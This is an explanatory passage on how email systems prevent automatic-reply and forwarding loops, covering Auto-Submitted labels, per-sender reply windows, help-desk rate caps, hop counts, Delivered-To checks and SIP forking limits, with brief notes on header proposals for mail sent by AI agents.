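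The distinction matters for AI agents too. Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, tells developers to classify a message as automated if it has any of four fields, including Microsoft's, and to have their agents skip it. Nylas promises almost no false positives, but Jitbit's experience suggests that such an agent would also skip some mail from people.

Senders often add several marks because they don't know which ones the recipient's software reads. David Skoll, quoted by George (2012) in *X-Auto-Response-Suppress header*, complained that Microsoft's software ignored Precedence and the standard mailing-list fields and sent out-of-office notices to the owners of lists. He set his mail filter to add Microsoft's field to all list mail. Tournoij puts three lines on his automatic replies:

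```
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied
X-Auto-Response-Suppress: All
Precedence: auto_reply
```

Moore's example program would recognise only the first, since "auto_reply" isn't among the Precedence values it checks. Recipients, in turn, can't be sure which marks a sender will use. One contributor to the mailing list of NANOG, a group of North American network operators, published a filter that checks for Auto-Submitted, three Precedence values, a null return path, several mailing-list fields and a field that marks scheduled jobs. He warned that a badly configured server might still ignore every mark a sender adds.

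### How far a label can be trusted

There appears to be no published measurement of what share of automatic mail carries Auto-Submitted, or any label. The closest is Tournoij's scan, which found that some systems use none of the well-defined marks. He gives no percentage, and his sample came from a personal archive and a company's, which may not resemble mail in general. For unlabelled messages he relies on clues such as a "noreply" address, a body with no plain-text version, or traces of the software library that composed the message. These clues can be wrong. Among 50,000 messages, he found the mark of one such library in five ordinary messages, as well as in thousands of newsletters and order confirmations.

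Without a reliable figure, it is hard to know how to treat an unlabelled message. In a 1995 draft, Palme wrote that a missing field means nobody knows whether a person sent the message, so programs also need other protection against loops. IANA's list describes "no" as equivalent to leaving the field out, which suggests that unlabelled mail comes from people. Palme's reading is safer while old responders and carelessly written scripts still send unlabelled mail.

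A label can also disappear before the recipient's program sees it. Leiba and Haardt warn that gateways to other services, such as text messaging, often drop header information that a program would need to stop a loop. Software that reads mail for an agent can also omit headers. Nylas's interface leaves out all headers unless the developer requests them, and its option for basic headers includes none of the automatic-reply marks. An agent connected this way could answer a correctly labelled vacation notice because its developer didn't request the header that marks it as automatic.

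Even a label that arrives intact may be wrong, because the sender writes it and nothing in Moore's standard verifies it. A program can label an automatic reply "no". A false "no" or a missing label can start a loop, while a false "auto-replied" does little harm with a vacation program, which just doesn't reply.

### Labels for mail from AI agents

None of the four keywords refers to AI, but the existing definitions cover much of what agents send. Palme counted a message as human if a person decided to send that particular message, no matter who composed the text. For example, if someone told a mail program to join a list and the program wrote the subscription command, he counted the command as human. By that test, a letter that a language model drafts and Ana approves needs no label. If her agent answers Carla without asking Ana, the reply should carry "auto-replied". Any responder that follows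 Moore will then leave the reply unanswered, even if that responder is an agent with a useful answer.

Some agents identify themselves in the text instead. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) includes a message whose sender began by stating that it was an AI agent with no person operating it. The agent also wrote that it had set up its own mail server and that its rules forbade it to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. A person or a language model can understand this statement, but a vacation program that checks only headers will miss it.

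Chuang and Gustafsson (2026), in *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, propose a label in the header. The authors, both at Google, define two fields, and either one declares that an agent sent the message. Agent-of gives the email addresses of the people responsible for the agent:

```
Agent-of: ana@example.org
```

Agent-attribution holds encoded data for software to read and can describe more complicated arrangements, such as shared or delegated responsibility. An agent that creates another SHOULD pass on the names of the people responsible.

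Unlike with Auto-Submitted, a recipient that uses these fields MUST verify that they are covered by a valid DKIM signature, which mail domains already use to sign messages. Before relying on the names of the responsible people, it MUST also check that their addresses match the domain that signed. A stranger's agent therefore couldn't name Ana as its owner without a signature from a matching domain. The signature doesn't show that the statement is true, and Chuang and Gustafsson call the label "simply a claim by the sender". An agent that leaves out both fields still looks like a person.

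The draft's fields are meant to let people recognise agents and complain to their owners. The draft doesn't mention Auto-Submitted or loops, and its fields don't distinguish an agent's first message from its hundredth reply. A responder could treat Agent-of as another reason not to answer, but the draft contains no instruction to do so.

The proposal is still at version 00, dated 19 June 2026, and expires on 21 December 2026. It is intended as an experimental document and was submitted through the Independent Stream, which is for documents outside the IETF's consensus process. Nothing in it has been registered with IANA.

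Two other drafts from 2026 deal with related problems but would not label mail. *AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026) proposes a field for web pages made wholly or partly with AI. Version 01, an independent submission intended as an informational document, was set to expire on 3 August 2026.

Farrell and Feng wrote the draft *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026) after a dispute on an IETF mailing list. Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, has an AI assistant draft his messages and reviews each one before sending it. Farrell argues that readers who suspect a message is mostly AI output can't be confident that they are talking to its sender, and may reasonably ignore it as they would spam. Farrell and Feng also warn that if several participants rely on such tools, the tools could take over the discussion and produce gibberish.

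The draft recommends that people be open about how they use AI, that others feel free to ask, and that the IETF write guidelines. It is at version 00, dated 30 July 2026, and expires on 31 January 2027. Its intended status is informational. Farrell doesn't expect it to become an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes its standards.

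## Limiting how often each sender is answered

An automatic message can arrive unlabeled, with an ordinary return path and Ana's address in the To line. None of the checks so far would catch it, but her program can still stop a loop if it keeps a record of whom it has answered. Under Moore's standard, an absence notice SHOULD NOT go to the same sender more than once within several days, and the recommended default is seven. The rule mostly spares people repeated notices, though Moore notes that it also limits the damage from loops.

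### The list of past replies

The suppression window is the period after a reply during which a responder will not answer the same sender again. With a window of seven days, Ana's program does the following for each message that has passed the other checks:

```
look up the sender's return path in the list of past replies
if the list shows a reply less than 7 days old:
    send nothing
otherwise:
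    record the address and the current time
    send the notice
```

The Unix vacation program keeps such a list. In one version, the list holds each address with the time of the last automatic reply to it, according to Ubuntu's manual page *vacation.sendmail*. In the version for OpenBSD, a Unix-like operating system, the window is one week by default, and users can change it.

According to an older OpenBSD manual, a window of 0 made the program answer every message, which the manual called "quite dangerous" because of loops between vacation programs. But in the current manual, 0 means that no sender ever gets more than one reply. Someone who copies this setting to an old machine to prevent repeat replies will therefore make it answer every message.

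### Two programs without labels

Suppose neither Ana's nor Ben's program labels its mail or checks for labels, but both have seven-day windows and empty lists. Ana writes to Ben and leaves.

1. Ben's program finds no record of Ana. It records her address and sends a notice.
2. Ana's program finds no record of Ben. It records his address and sends a notice.
3. Ben's program finds that it answered Ana a few seconds ago, and sends nothing.

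The exchange ends after two automatic messages. It would also end after two if only Ben's program had a window, and after three if only Ana's did. Nothing happens when the windows expire a week later, because neither program has a message left to answer.

A window therefore needs no cooperation from the other program, unlike a label, but it must be longer than the loop's round trip. In Von Rospach's three-month loop, a message took at least two hours to come back. A seven-day window on the responder would have ended that loop after one reply. A half-hour window would never have stopped it, because it would have expired before each message returned.

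### When two replies are the same

Moore's rule applies to "the same response", so a program with several notices has to decide which of them count as the same. Showalter and Freed settle this for Sieve, the mail-filtering language. Suppose Ana uses this script:

```
require "vacation";
if header :contains "subject" "invoice" {
    vacation :days 7 "I am away. Please write to accounts@example.org.";
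} else {
    vacation :days 7 "I am away until Monday 16 March.";
}
```

If Carla writes about the budget and then about an invoice, she gets both notices, because Sieve tracks each combination of address and notice separately. By default, Sieve treats two notices as the same if their text, subject, From address and format setting are all identical. Ana can instead give both notices the same name with the ":handle" option, and Carla would then get only the first.

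Separate tracking slightly weakens the protection against loops, because a script with ten notices can send ten messages to the same address within a window. The number of messages is still limited to the number of notices Ana wrote.

Sieve scripts can insert the incoming subject into the reply, as in "Automatic response to: Budget meeting". In a loop between two such scripts, the subject would grow with every reply, so each notice would look new and the window would never apply. Showalter and Freed prevent this by requiring programs to compare the notices as the user wrote them, before inserting anything.

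The window in their standard can't be zero. The default is normally seven days, and if a site sets a maximum, it must be more than seven. *Sieve Vacation Extension* (George and Leiba, 2011) added windows in seconds for shorter absences. In its first example, senders get a notice that the recipient is in a meeting, and the same sender doesn't get it again for at least half an hour.

Servers may set a minimum interval between replies to the same sender and use it in place of any shorter one. The default minimum in Dovecot, a widely used mail server, is one day, according to its documentation, *Pigeonhole Sieve*. With that minimum, a colleague who gets Ana's meeting notice in the morning won't get the same notice again during her afternoon meeting.

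George and Leiba also allow a window of zero, which turns suppression off. Their example is a customer-service address that acknowledges every request and promises an answer within one business day. With suppression off, the address depends entirely on labels and the other checks to avoid loops. George and Leiba advise programmers to consider how many replies a small window could produce, and allow them to add further limits.

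### Senders whose address keeps changing

A window fails if the other program uses a new address each time. Suppose Ana writes to a company that gives every support request its own address:

1. The company acknowledges her request from support+1041@example.com.
2. Ana's program has no record of that address, so it sends a notice there.
3. The company's system treats the notice as a new request and acknowledges it from support+1042@example.com.
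4. Ana's program has no record of that address either, and sends another notice.

The list grows by one address per round without stopping the loop, and it may also lose useful entries. Showalter and Freed let programs limit the list to 1,000 replies and recommend discarding the oldest first. At one round every ten seconds, the loop would fill such a list in under three hours and push out Carla's entry, so she could get a second notice.

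Mailing lists also vary their return paths. John Levine, quoted in *BATV breaks rfc2821bis?* (2008), a discussion on an IETF mailing list, dated the practice to at least 1998. Lists include details of the message and the recipient so that they can tell which delivery a bounce refers to. The message details make every posting look like mail from a new sender. Recipient details don't cause this problem, because with those alone Ana sees the same address each time a given list sends her mail.

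BATV adds a tag to the return path of ordinary mail so that a server can recognise genuine bounces. In *SMTP store and forward requires DSN for integrity* (2005), a contributor to the NANOG list warned that BATV would break systems that rely on a stable return path, including automatic responders. Levine had written that he almost never came across such systems. The effect on loops depends on how often the tag changes. If it changes daily, a responder set to answer each sender once every seven days will answer once a day instead, which is still infrequent enough to stop a fast loop.

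Ana's program could instead look up the From address while still sending its reply to the return path. This would defeat BATV tags, but Ned Freed (2008) noted in *vacation programs* that the From line of a re-sent message still names the original author. If Carla re-sent two letters by different people, she would count as two senders and get two notices. This is a minor nuisance, but the method also fails against a help desk that changes the From address with every ticket.

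Another option is to ignore everything after the plus sign, or to count all mail from a domain together. Counting by domain would stop the loop with support@example.com, but then only one person at a large mail provider could get Ana's notice each week.

### Lost records

The window also fails if the program loses its list or can't write to it. LeFebvre suspected this in the 1989 SunSpots loop. A program that sends first and records afterwards will keep sending if every attempt to record fails. A safer program records first and sends nothing if that fails. If it crashes after recording but before sending, one person misses a notice for a week, which does less harm than a loop.

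Software updates can remove the protection too. In *autoreply limit not honored when using smartermail*, nextdoordigital reported that Plesk, a control panel for web hosting, had stopped applying its daily limit on replies to each address, at least with the SmarterMail mail server. Loops followed whenever a Plesk responder exchanged mail with another responder that also lacked a working limit.

### Help desks that acknowledge each other

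Help-desk software turns each incoming email into a ticket, a numbered record that employees work through, and usually sends the customer an acknowledgement. If the customer's address also belongs to a help desk, the acknowledgement becomes a ticket there. The second system then sends its own acknowledgement, and the first system opens another ticket.

This happened to a customer of the help-desk company Freshdesk, who described it in *Break a notification loop* (2022). Each acknowledgement from the other system had a new ticket number in its subject. The loop created hundreds of tickets before the customer turned off acknowledgements. The usual remedy is to turn them off briefly, because one missing reply ends the loop. HappyFox, another vendor, also recommends this, and then deleting the unwanted tickets in bulk.

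A help desk can avoid opening a new ticket if it recognises that a message belongs to an existing ticket. A Freshdesk employee wrote in *Prevent Auto-Responder Wars* (2012), a long-running customer forum thread, that absence notices from Outlook's web version keep the references to the message they answer, while Gmail's arrive as new emails.

The same employee wrote in 2017 that for more than three years Freshdesk had not sent acknowledgements in reply to mail with an Auto-Submitted label or certain Precedence values. One customer still got hundreds of tickets from a web host that had begun using Salesforce, because the host's mail had no proper label. Other customers in the thread reported more than 1,000 tickets in one morning in 2018 and about 2,000 emails in 2019. In November 2025 another customer wrote in *Break a notification loop* that thousands of automatic replies were arriving "fairly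 regularly". These support forum complaints don't show how common such loops are, but they do show that checking labels was not enough to prevent them.

Several Freshdesk customers asked for a minimum wait before the same address could be notified again. One suggested a few minutes or an hour, and another pointed to Gmail, which sends its vacation reply to each contact at most once every four days. A participant in *How to prevent a bounce back loop?* (2011) cited the rival product Desk.com, which let companies set a minimum interval between acknowledgements to the same person. Desk.com suggested at least 24 hours, which the participant thought excessive. Freshdesk employees in that thread said the company temporarily blocked contacts it suspected of spam, but they gave no threshold.

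### Rate caps

Other vendors publish their thresholds. Most use a rate cap, which limits the number of messages per sender in a given period. A suppression window is effectively a rate cap of one message per period.

Some caps apply only to outgoing acknowledgements. HappyFox sends each contact at most 15 new-ticket acknowledgements in five minutes. According to Oracle's *How do I configure profile options for inbound and outbound email?*, the default limit in its Fusion Service product is three in an hour.

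Other limits apply to incoming mail. Zendesk accepts 20 emails an hour from one user, holds the next 20 for review and rejects the rest. Oracle's *Email Loop Detection* lists a default limit of 23 emails in 12 hours for its B2C Service product. The system deletes the 24th and sends no reply, which breaks the loop. BMC's *Detecting email loops* lists a default of ten emails in ten minutes, after which the system alerts an administrator and blocks the sender.

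Jira Service Management counts emails over 15 minutes and lets the administrator set the threshold, according to Atlassian's *How to solve Jira Service Management mail loops*. In an old bug report, *JIRA application restarts reset the Message Threshold in JIRA*, Maduro gives the default as five and complains that every restart restored it.

A cap stops a fast loop much as a window does. If a message comes back every ten seconds, Zendesk's limit takes effect after a little over three minutes, and the other system then has nothing to answer. A slower loop stays within a cap of *k* messages per period *W* if each round trip takes *W*/*k* or longer. For Zendesk, this is 60 minutes divided by 20, or three minutes. A loop at exactly that pace still produces 480 tickets a day.

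| System | Limit per sender | Shortest round trip that escapes | Messages a day at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| HappyFox | 15 acknowledgements in 5 minutes | 20 seconds | 4,320 |
| BMC | 10 emails in 10 minutes | 1 minute | 1,440 |
| Jira, with the old default | 5 emails in 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 480 |
| Zendesk | 20 emails in 1 hour | 3 minutes | 480 |
| Oracle Fusion Service | 3 acknowledgements in 1 hour | 20 minutes | 72 |
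| Oracle B2C Service | 23 emails in 12 hours | about 31 minutes | 46 |
| Seven-day window | 1 reply in 7 days | 7 days | 1 a week |

The last column counts messages in one direction only. A loop can also exceed these figures if the other system changes its address, and Zendesk warns that its cap doesn't work in that case.

Some loops are too slow for any of the caps in the table to stop. In 2017, a participant in *Prevent Auto-Responder Wars* reported that an exchange with Microsoft's automated support system for Office 365 was creating about one ticket an hour. Von Rospach's loop was even slower.

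Freshdesk's customers repeatedly suggested comparing messages to catch such cases. Oracle B2C Service deletes duplicates only if the address, subject, body and sending date all match. Each reply in a loop has a new date, so this check mainly catches extra copies of the same email. Ignoring the date would help, but not when a new ticket number in the subject makes each message different.

### What each limit costs

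The main drawback of a long window is that someone with a second, different question gets no reply. This matters little for a vacation notice. If Carla writes about the budget on Monday and a contract on Thursday, she already knows from Monday's notice that Ana is away. If Ana has something specific to say about contracts, she can write a separate notice for them.

Leaving a sender's second message unanswered matters more for a help desk. A customer who reports a broken printer at nine and a billing error at eleven expects two ticket numbers. With a 24-hour window, the second report gets no acknowledgement, and the customer may send it again or phone to ask whether it arrived. All the caps in the table would allow both acknowledgements.

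Caps affect people who send a lot of mail, and they do more harm when they apply to incoming messages. A business commented on *About mail loops and Zendesk email*, an article by Zendesk product manager Sean Cusick, that its customers often send more than 20 nearly identical emails, with different names and serial numbers. Those customers reach Zendesk's limit with legitimate requests.

Blocks can also last a long time. A sender blocked by BMC's system stays blocked until an administrator intervenes. Oracle's support page for B2C Service explains that rejected emails also count towards the limit, so someone who keeps writing at the same rate stays blocked indefinitely. But Kayako's *Fixing the Issue With Auto-Response Email Creating Endless Loop* describes a block that ends after a set time.

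Administrators can exempt trusted senders, but this weakens the protection. Zendesk's exemption raises the limit tenfold, which would let a loop create 4,800 tickets a day. Atlassian advises against exempting trusted domains, because out-of-office replies come from those domains too.

Limiting only the acknowledgements is a better way to stop reply loops. It breaks the chain just as well, and if the system mistakes a busy customer for a loop, the customer loses a confirmation but the request still arrives. It would also make a low daily limit practical, since a cap of ten acknowledgements a day would stop the hourly Office 365 loop within half a day without shutting out the busy correspondents Von Rospach worried about.

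Zendesk takes this approach when it recognises the sender as another Zendesk account. According to Zendesk, the system still creates a ticket but sends no automatic notification, and the other company still receives any reply an employee writes.

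## Stopping messages that circulate between servers

Limits on replies can't stop a forwarding loop, such as the one between Ana's work and home accounts, because nobody is replying. The servers can stop it by reading what earlier servers wrote in the message's header.

### Counting Received lines

Suppose somebody writes to Ana's work address, and both of her servers refuse messages with more than 25 Received lines.

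1. The work server adds a Received line and forwards the message to her home address.
2. The home server counts the lines, adds one of its own and sends the message back to work.
3. Each further round trip adds two lines, and both servers keep accepting the message.
4. After about 12 round trips, one server finds too many lines and refuses the message. The sender gets a bounce.

When the mail server sendmail bounces a message for exceeding the hop limit, the bounce contains the error "too many hops", followed by the limit. According to O'Reilly's *MaxHopCount*, sendmail also counts three less common header lines. If an administrator forgets to fill in the limit, it becomes zero and all mail fails.

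Only one server in the circle has to count. If the servers have different limits, the lowest one decides when the loop ends.

Klensin's draft revision of the SMTP standard calls counting Received lines an "effective, although rarely optimal" way to detect loops. Servers that use this method SHOULD set a high threshold, normally at least 100 lines. Servers MUST be able to detect and stop trivial loops, whatever method they use. The current standard, Klensin's RFC 5321 (2008), gives the same advice.

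The revision has been finished for some time but isn't yet a standard. In May 2026 it was in the RFC Editor's publication queue, held up by another document that it cites, according to the IETF's *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)*. A companion document, *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026), had joined the queue by November, when it was held up by questions its authors had yet to answer.

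### How many hops are too many

Most mail software has a default limit well below 100. The last column of the table shows how long the Unix-Wizards loop of 1983 would have run under each limit, given that its message gained two Received lines about every 39 minutes.

| Software | Default limit | Round trips between two servers | Time at the 1983 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| sendmail | 25 | about 12 | 8 hours |
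| Exim | 30 | 15 | 10 hours |
| HCL Domino 12 | 40 | 20 | 13 hours |
| Postfix | 50 | 25 | 16 hours |
| qmail | 100 | 50 | 33 hours |

The figures for qmail are upper bounds, because it also counts the Delivered-To lines described below.

A low limit on Received lines ends loops sooner but can also reject ordinary mail. Bernstein noted in the 1990s that some legitimate messages had 20 or more Received lines, and the numbers have probably grown since. Ian Jackson, who ran mail systems for the Xen software project, told Exim's developers in *Default received_headers_max should be increased dramatically* (Jackson, 2020) that a limit of 25 had blocked a genuine message. A message he had sent to a list at work that morning had 17 Received lines.

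Jackson's explanation was that organisations now split mail handling among more machines. Spam filtering often has its own server, sometimes for outgoing mail as well as incoming. Microsoft's Exchange adds three lines each time a message passes through it, and an organisation partway through moving to the online version can add seven. Each mailing list or forwarding address on the route may repeat many of these steps. He proposed raising Exim's default from 30 to 100, and said that faster computers had made it less urgent to stop a loop early.

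Pennock (2020), an Exim developer, replied that he had seen messages reach 30 only because of a loop, but he thought 100 was reasonable. Dukhovni (2020) suggested 50, noting that many messages leaving Exim go on to a Postfix server, which would reject them at 50 anyway. He had seen no complaints about that limit.

Exim's default limit was still 30 Received lines in February 2023, when Vetterlein investigated a suspected loop and found a genuine message with 29 (*suspected mail loop*, 2023). It was an IBM announcement that an office was closed because of a water leak. He guessed at most of the route, which probably began on a laptop and went through a gateway, a central server, a group server, an automation system, a list server and several virus checks. The message then passed through his own relay and his internet provider before reaching his server. He expected later notices to take the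 same route, so he raised his limit to 50.

HCL had a similar problem with Domino. It raised the default hop limit from 25 to 40 to avoid bounces that wrongly reported a routing loop, according to its note *SPR # BRISBY6JWN fixed in 12.0 release*.

These are individual cases, and nobody seems to have measured how often hop limits reject good mail. But a false rejection tends to recur, because the next message on the same route will have just as many hops. The recipient may also be unable to fix the problem if someone else runs the server with the low limit.

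Raising the limit from 30 to 100 adds 70 transfers for each message caught in a loop, and a bad forwarding rule can catch a lot of messages. In *Sendmail rejects incoming messages with large number of 'received' headers* (Chen, 2005), a FreeBSD user asked how to get around the limit because sendmail was rejecting some of the mail he fetched from another account. Chen replied that the user would appreciate the limit once he had thousands of emails bouncing between two misconfigured servers. With 1,000 trapped messages, the higher limit would mean 70,000 extra transfers, which is a nuisance but not usually a disaster for a modern server. For a simple circle, then, a limit of 50 or 100 is better than 25.

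### Replies start from zero

No hop limit, high or low, will stop Ana's and Ben's vacation programs from answering each other, because the count restarts with every reply.

Sendmail has a switch that starts a message at a higher hop count, though O'Reilly's *-h* lists it as deprecated. Ben's program could in principle use it to continue the count from Ana's notice. But the next server would count only the Received lines in the new header and miss the earlier hops. Palme's "loopstep" number would have avoided this.

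### Many copies, each within the limit

A hop limit restricts how far each copy of a message can travel, but not how many copies there are. Suppose every account in a loop forwards to two others, a gain of 2, and each step adds one Received line. A limit of 25 then allows 2 to the power 25 copies, or 33,554,432, in the last round, and about 67 million transfers in all rounds combined.

Raising the limit from 25 to 50 only doubles the length of a simple loop, but when the copies double at each step, it multiplies the number in the last round by another 33 million. The total also depends on how many lines each step adds. If every forwarding step adds five, a limit of 25 allows only five doublings, or 32 copies.

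The best-documented case comes from internet telephony, where the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) sets up calls and servers called proxies forward the call requests. A proxy can fork a request, or send it to several destinations, for example to ring a person's desk phone and mobile together. Each request carries a number called Max-Forwards, which normally starts at 70. Each proxy lowers it by one, and proxies stop forwarding the request when the number reaches zero.

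In *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (RFC 5393; Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008), the main example is an attack that uses two proxies with two accounts on each, though a single account on one server can be enough. The attacker sends four messages to set every account to forward to both accounts on the other proxy, then places one call. The call becomes two requests, then four, then eight. By the time Max-Forwards runs out, there could be 2^71 requests, or about 2.4 billion trillion.

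Engineers tried a version of this at a test event for SIP software, using more than two proxies and a hop limit of no more than 20. After a handful of messages, the proxies began flooding each other. A few crashed or restarted and then rejoined. The engineers let the test run for several hours and calculated that it would have taken just under ten days to finish.

Sparks and colleagues estimate that a limit of 70 would have stretched this to 3 trillion years. If the traffic doubled at each hop, the figure should be nearer 30 trillion, since 50 more doublings multiply ten days by about 10^15. Either way, a limit of 70 offers no practical protection.

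Lowering the limit was rejected as a remedy because it would also stop legitimate requests from reaching distant destinations. Instead, a proxy that forks a request MUST check that the request isn't looping. The recommended method is to add a mark calculated from the request's destination and anything else that affects where it goes next. If the request returns, the proxy repeats the calculation and rejects the request as a loop if the result matches the mark. A different result means that the request is back for another purpose, such as reaching a different account, and may continue.

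With this check on both proxies, the attack produces 14 forwarded requests (2 + 4 + 4 + 4). The first call forks into two requests, and those fork into four. Two of the four have returned to the account where the call began, so the proxy rejects them. The other two fork into four, two of which are repeats. The remaining two fork into four more, all repeats.

The check works less well with more accounts, because a request can pass through all of them in many different orders before it returns to one. If ten accounts each forward to the whole group, they produce 9,864,100 forwarded requests even when every proxy checks for loops.

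To deal with this, Sparks and colleagues added a second number, Max-Breadth, which limits how many branches of a request can be active at once. The recommended value is 60. A proxy that forks a request in two might give each branch 30, and those branches must divide their 30 among any branches of their own. When a branch finishes, its share becomes available again.

Max-Breadth therefore slows the flood without making it smaller, which gives network operators time to notice and intervene. A stricter design would have stopped proxies from reusing the shares of finished branches, limiting each call to 60 transactions in total. The designers rejected it because they believed it would break existing systems, some of which legitimately try many destinations one after another.

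### Recognising a message that has come back

The Delivered-To line in an email's header records an address that has already received the message. Dukhovni and Levine (2022), in *The Delivered-To Message Header Field*, credit qmail with introducing it in 1998, although Bernstein described it in a 1997 note. The mail servers Postfix and Courier adopted it soon afterwards.

Before delivering a message, the server writes the Delivered-To line it is about to add and looks for an identical one in the header. If it finds one, the delivery fails. Otherwise it adds the line and delivers the message. For Ana's two accounts, the process looks like this:

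1. The work server finds no Delivered-To line. It adds one for ana@work.example and forwards the message.
2. The home server adds one for ana@home.example and forwards the message back.
3. The work server finds its own line and refuses the message.

At that point the header contains these two lines, along with the Received lines:

```
Delivered-To: ana@home.example
Delivered-To: ana@work.example
```

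The loop ends after one round trip instead of 12 or 50. The mark also handles Bernstein's example of a user with three accounts, each forwarding to the other two. If all three servers check for the mark, they forward ten copies and the sender gets six bounces, compared with 2 to the power 50 under a hop limit alone. Six bounces are still confusing when the message has arrived, but an administrator can tolerate them.

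A repeated address is better evidence of a loop than a repeated server. *Delivered-To Email Header Field* (RFC 9228; Crocker, 2022) explains that a message may legitimately pass through the same server twice, for instance on its way to a mailing list and again on its way to a subscriber. Someone may also get two copies of a message if the sender wrote both to them and to a list they belong to. Each copy has its own header, so neither looks like a repeat. But if the same copy reaches the same address twice, something is almost certainly wrong. Crocker gives the example of two mailing lists that subscribe to each other.

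His document also includes a message that passes through a mailing list and a university forwarding address on its way to a mailbox. It arrives with five Received lines and three Delivered-To lines. The three addresses are all different, so the check would let the message through no matter how long the route became.

The mark can catch loops that hop counting misses. In *loop homework, not an experiment, draft-crocker-email-deliveredto* (Dukhovni, 2021), an IETF mailing list exchange, Ned Freed described accounts on a single system that forward to each other in a circle. The message never leaves the system, so usually no server adds a Received line and the hop count stays the same, but each forwarding step adds a Delivered-To line. Dukhovni added that this works only if the system delivers to one recipient at a time, since the line names only one.

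People disagree about how much Delivered-To adds in practice. One participant on the same list wrote in 2021 that his company's mail server had never needed it in 25 years. Varshavchik (2021), in *spinning our wheels*, replied that it breaks most loops right away, before the message has gone back and forth many times. Varshavchik, who wrote the Courier mail server, still thought that servers must count Received lines. Levine (2021), in *Delivered-to and Return-path*, explained that the count is needed because Delivered-To misses plenty of loops. He listed no examples, but they would include loops in which no server checks Delivered-To and loops in which the address changes on every trip.

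X-Loop, one of the unofficial fields that Tournoij found in his mail archive, applies the same idea to individual programs. A forwarding script adds an X-Loop line with its own address and ignores any message that already has that line. A line containing only "yes" is less useful, because another script that uses the same line would ignore a message it had never handled. Vacation notices rarely include the X-Loop or Delivered-To lines of the message they answer.

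Dave Crocker's RFC is experimental and did not go through the IETF's approval process. It asks servers to record the address used for delivery, but existing software often writes an internal name that nobody can send mail to. The difference hardly matters for stopping loops, as long as a server always writes the same thing for the same mailbox.

### Forged and missing marks

All these methods rely on header lines that anyone can write. Dukhovni and Levine report that spammers have sometimes added the exact Delivered-To line that a server was about to add. The server then treated the message as looping and sent a bounce to the return path the spammer had forged. A sender could cause the same false bounce with a hundred invented Received lines. Klensin and Murchison advise against trusting Received lines automatically, since they are easy to create.

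Missing lines are a more serious problem, because they can let a loop run forever. Suppose Ana's home server removes all Received and Delivered-To lines before forwarding, perhaps to hide the names of internal machines. The message then looks new to her work server on every trip. The home server could still stop the loop if it checked for its own mark before removing anything, because the work server leaves that mark in place.

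If both servers remove each other's lines, neither can detect the loop. Sparks and colleagues warn of this problem in SIP, where some systems connect two networks and hide as much as possible about each side from the other. A call that passes into the ordinary telephone network and back can also lose its history. Sparks and colleagues suggest that when an incoming request causes a system to send a new one, the system should carry over the Max-Breadth value. Few other parts of either set of standards preserve a limit when a system creates a new message.

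The list manager ezmlm keeps the incoming Received lines by default so that people can trace messages. But mail that passes through a list and then a sublist can accumulate enough lines to exceed sendmail's limit and be mistaken for a loop. ezmlm-idx's *Limiting Received headers in outgoing messages* explains how to reduce the number of lines, though this makes messages harder to trace.

In *maximum hop count exceeded*, a discussion among users of another list manager, Mailman, one participant objected that problems are painful to trace without those lines, and suggested removing only the ones that the list's own server adds, except for one. The administrator can find the steps that the removed lines recorded in the server's logs. This is a sensible compromise because every trip through the list still adds at least one line, so a looping message will eventually reach the limit.

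## Keeping automatic replies off mailing lists

A vacation notice that reaches a mailing list goes to every subscriber, and some of them may have automatic responders too. The notice is a new message with a new header, so neither a hop limit nor a Delivered-To line connects it with the message it answers.

### How three responders can flood a list

Suppose Dora's gardening list has 2,000 subscribers, and three of them are away with poorly designed automatic responders running. Each program replies to the list's address after every post except its own.

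1. Dora posts "Pruning in March". All three responders answer, which puts 3 notices on the list.
2. Each notice reaches the two responders that didn't write it, and both answer. The list now carries 6 more.
3. Each of those 6 draws two answers, for another 12.

The number of automatic posts doubles with every round. After ten rounds, the list has carried 3,069 of them and made about 6.1 million deliveries. If each round takes a minute, this takes ten minutes.

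With *k* such responders, the gain is *k* − 1 and round *n* contains *k*(*k* − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ posts. One more careless subscriber therefore makes a great difference:

| Careless responders | Gain | Automatic posts in ten rounds | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 3,069 | 6.1 million |
| 4 | 3 | 118,096 | 236 million |

One careful responder is enough to prevent a loop between two people, but on this list any two careless responders can keep a loop going, no matter how many others are careful. A single program can also keep one going if it answers its own notices, as Carson's did on SunSpots.

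A suppression window would limit the number of notices. If each of the three programs answered the list's address only once a week, the list would carry 3 notices. If they recorded authors instead, each would answer Dora and the other two absentees once, for a total of 9.

### 477 copies of one notice

On 22 August 2022, a mailing list about the database of RIPE, a forum for European network operators, received 477 copies of the same out-of-office message. INCIBE-CERT's *Autoresponders* (2022), a post by Spain's national computer security response team, lists four faults in the responder: it started running only when its owner returned to the office, it answered every message with no waiting period, it answered mailing lists, and it answered its own notice when the list sent it back. Correcting any one of the last three would have prevented the loop.

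The list had labelled its mail "Precedence: list", but the responder ignored the label. INCIBE-CERT adds that the notices came from inside the organisation that ran the list, so each round trip was probably very short. The list's owner, Davies (2022), apologised the same day and told subscribers that the copies were gone from the archive. Neither message gives the number of subscribers, but every thousand subscribers would mean 477,000 deliveries.

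### What a responder can do

Ana's program can avoid all this by answering only mail that names her as a recipient. The rule works even if the list's software is badly configured, because it doesn't rely on any label.

In *RFC3834*, Stuart (2004) recommended the new standard to network operators in the month it appeared. List managers had been sending gentle reminders to subscribers whose automatic responders replied to lists, and they could now cite an official document.

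Moore also lets a responder ignore any message with a header field whose name begins with "List-". Dora's post might arrive with these lines:

```
Return-Path: <owner-gardening@lists.example.com>
From: Dora <dora@example.com>
To: gardening@lists.example.com
Precedence: list
List-Id: <gardening.lists.example.com>
List-Post: <mailto:gardening@lists.example.com>
```

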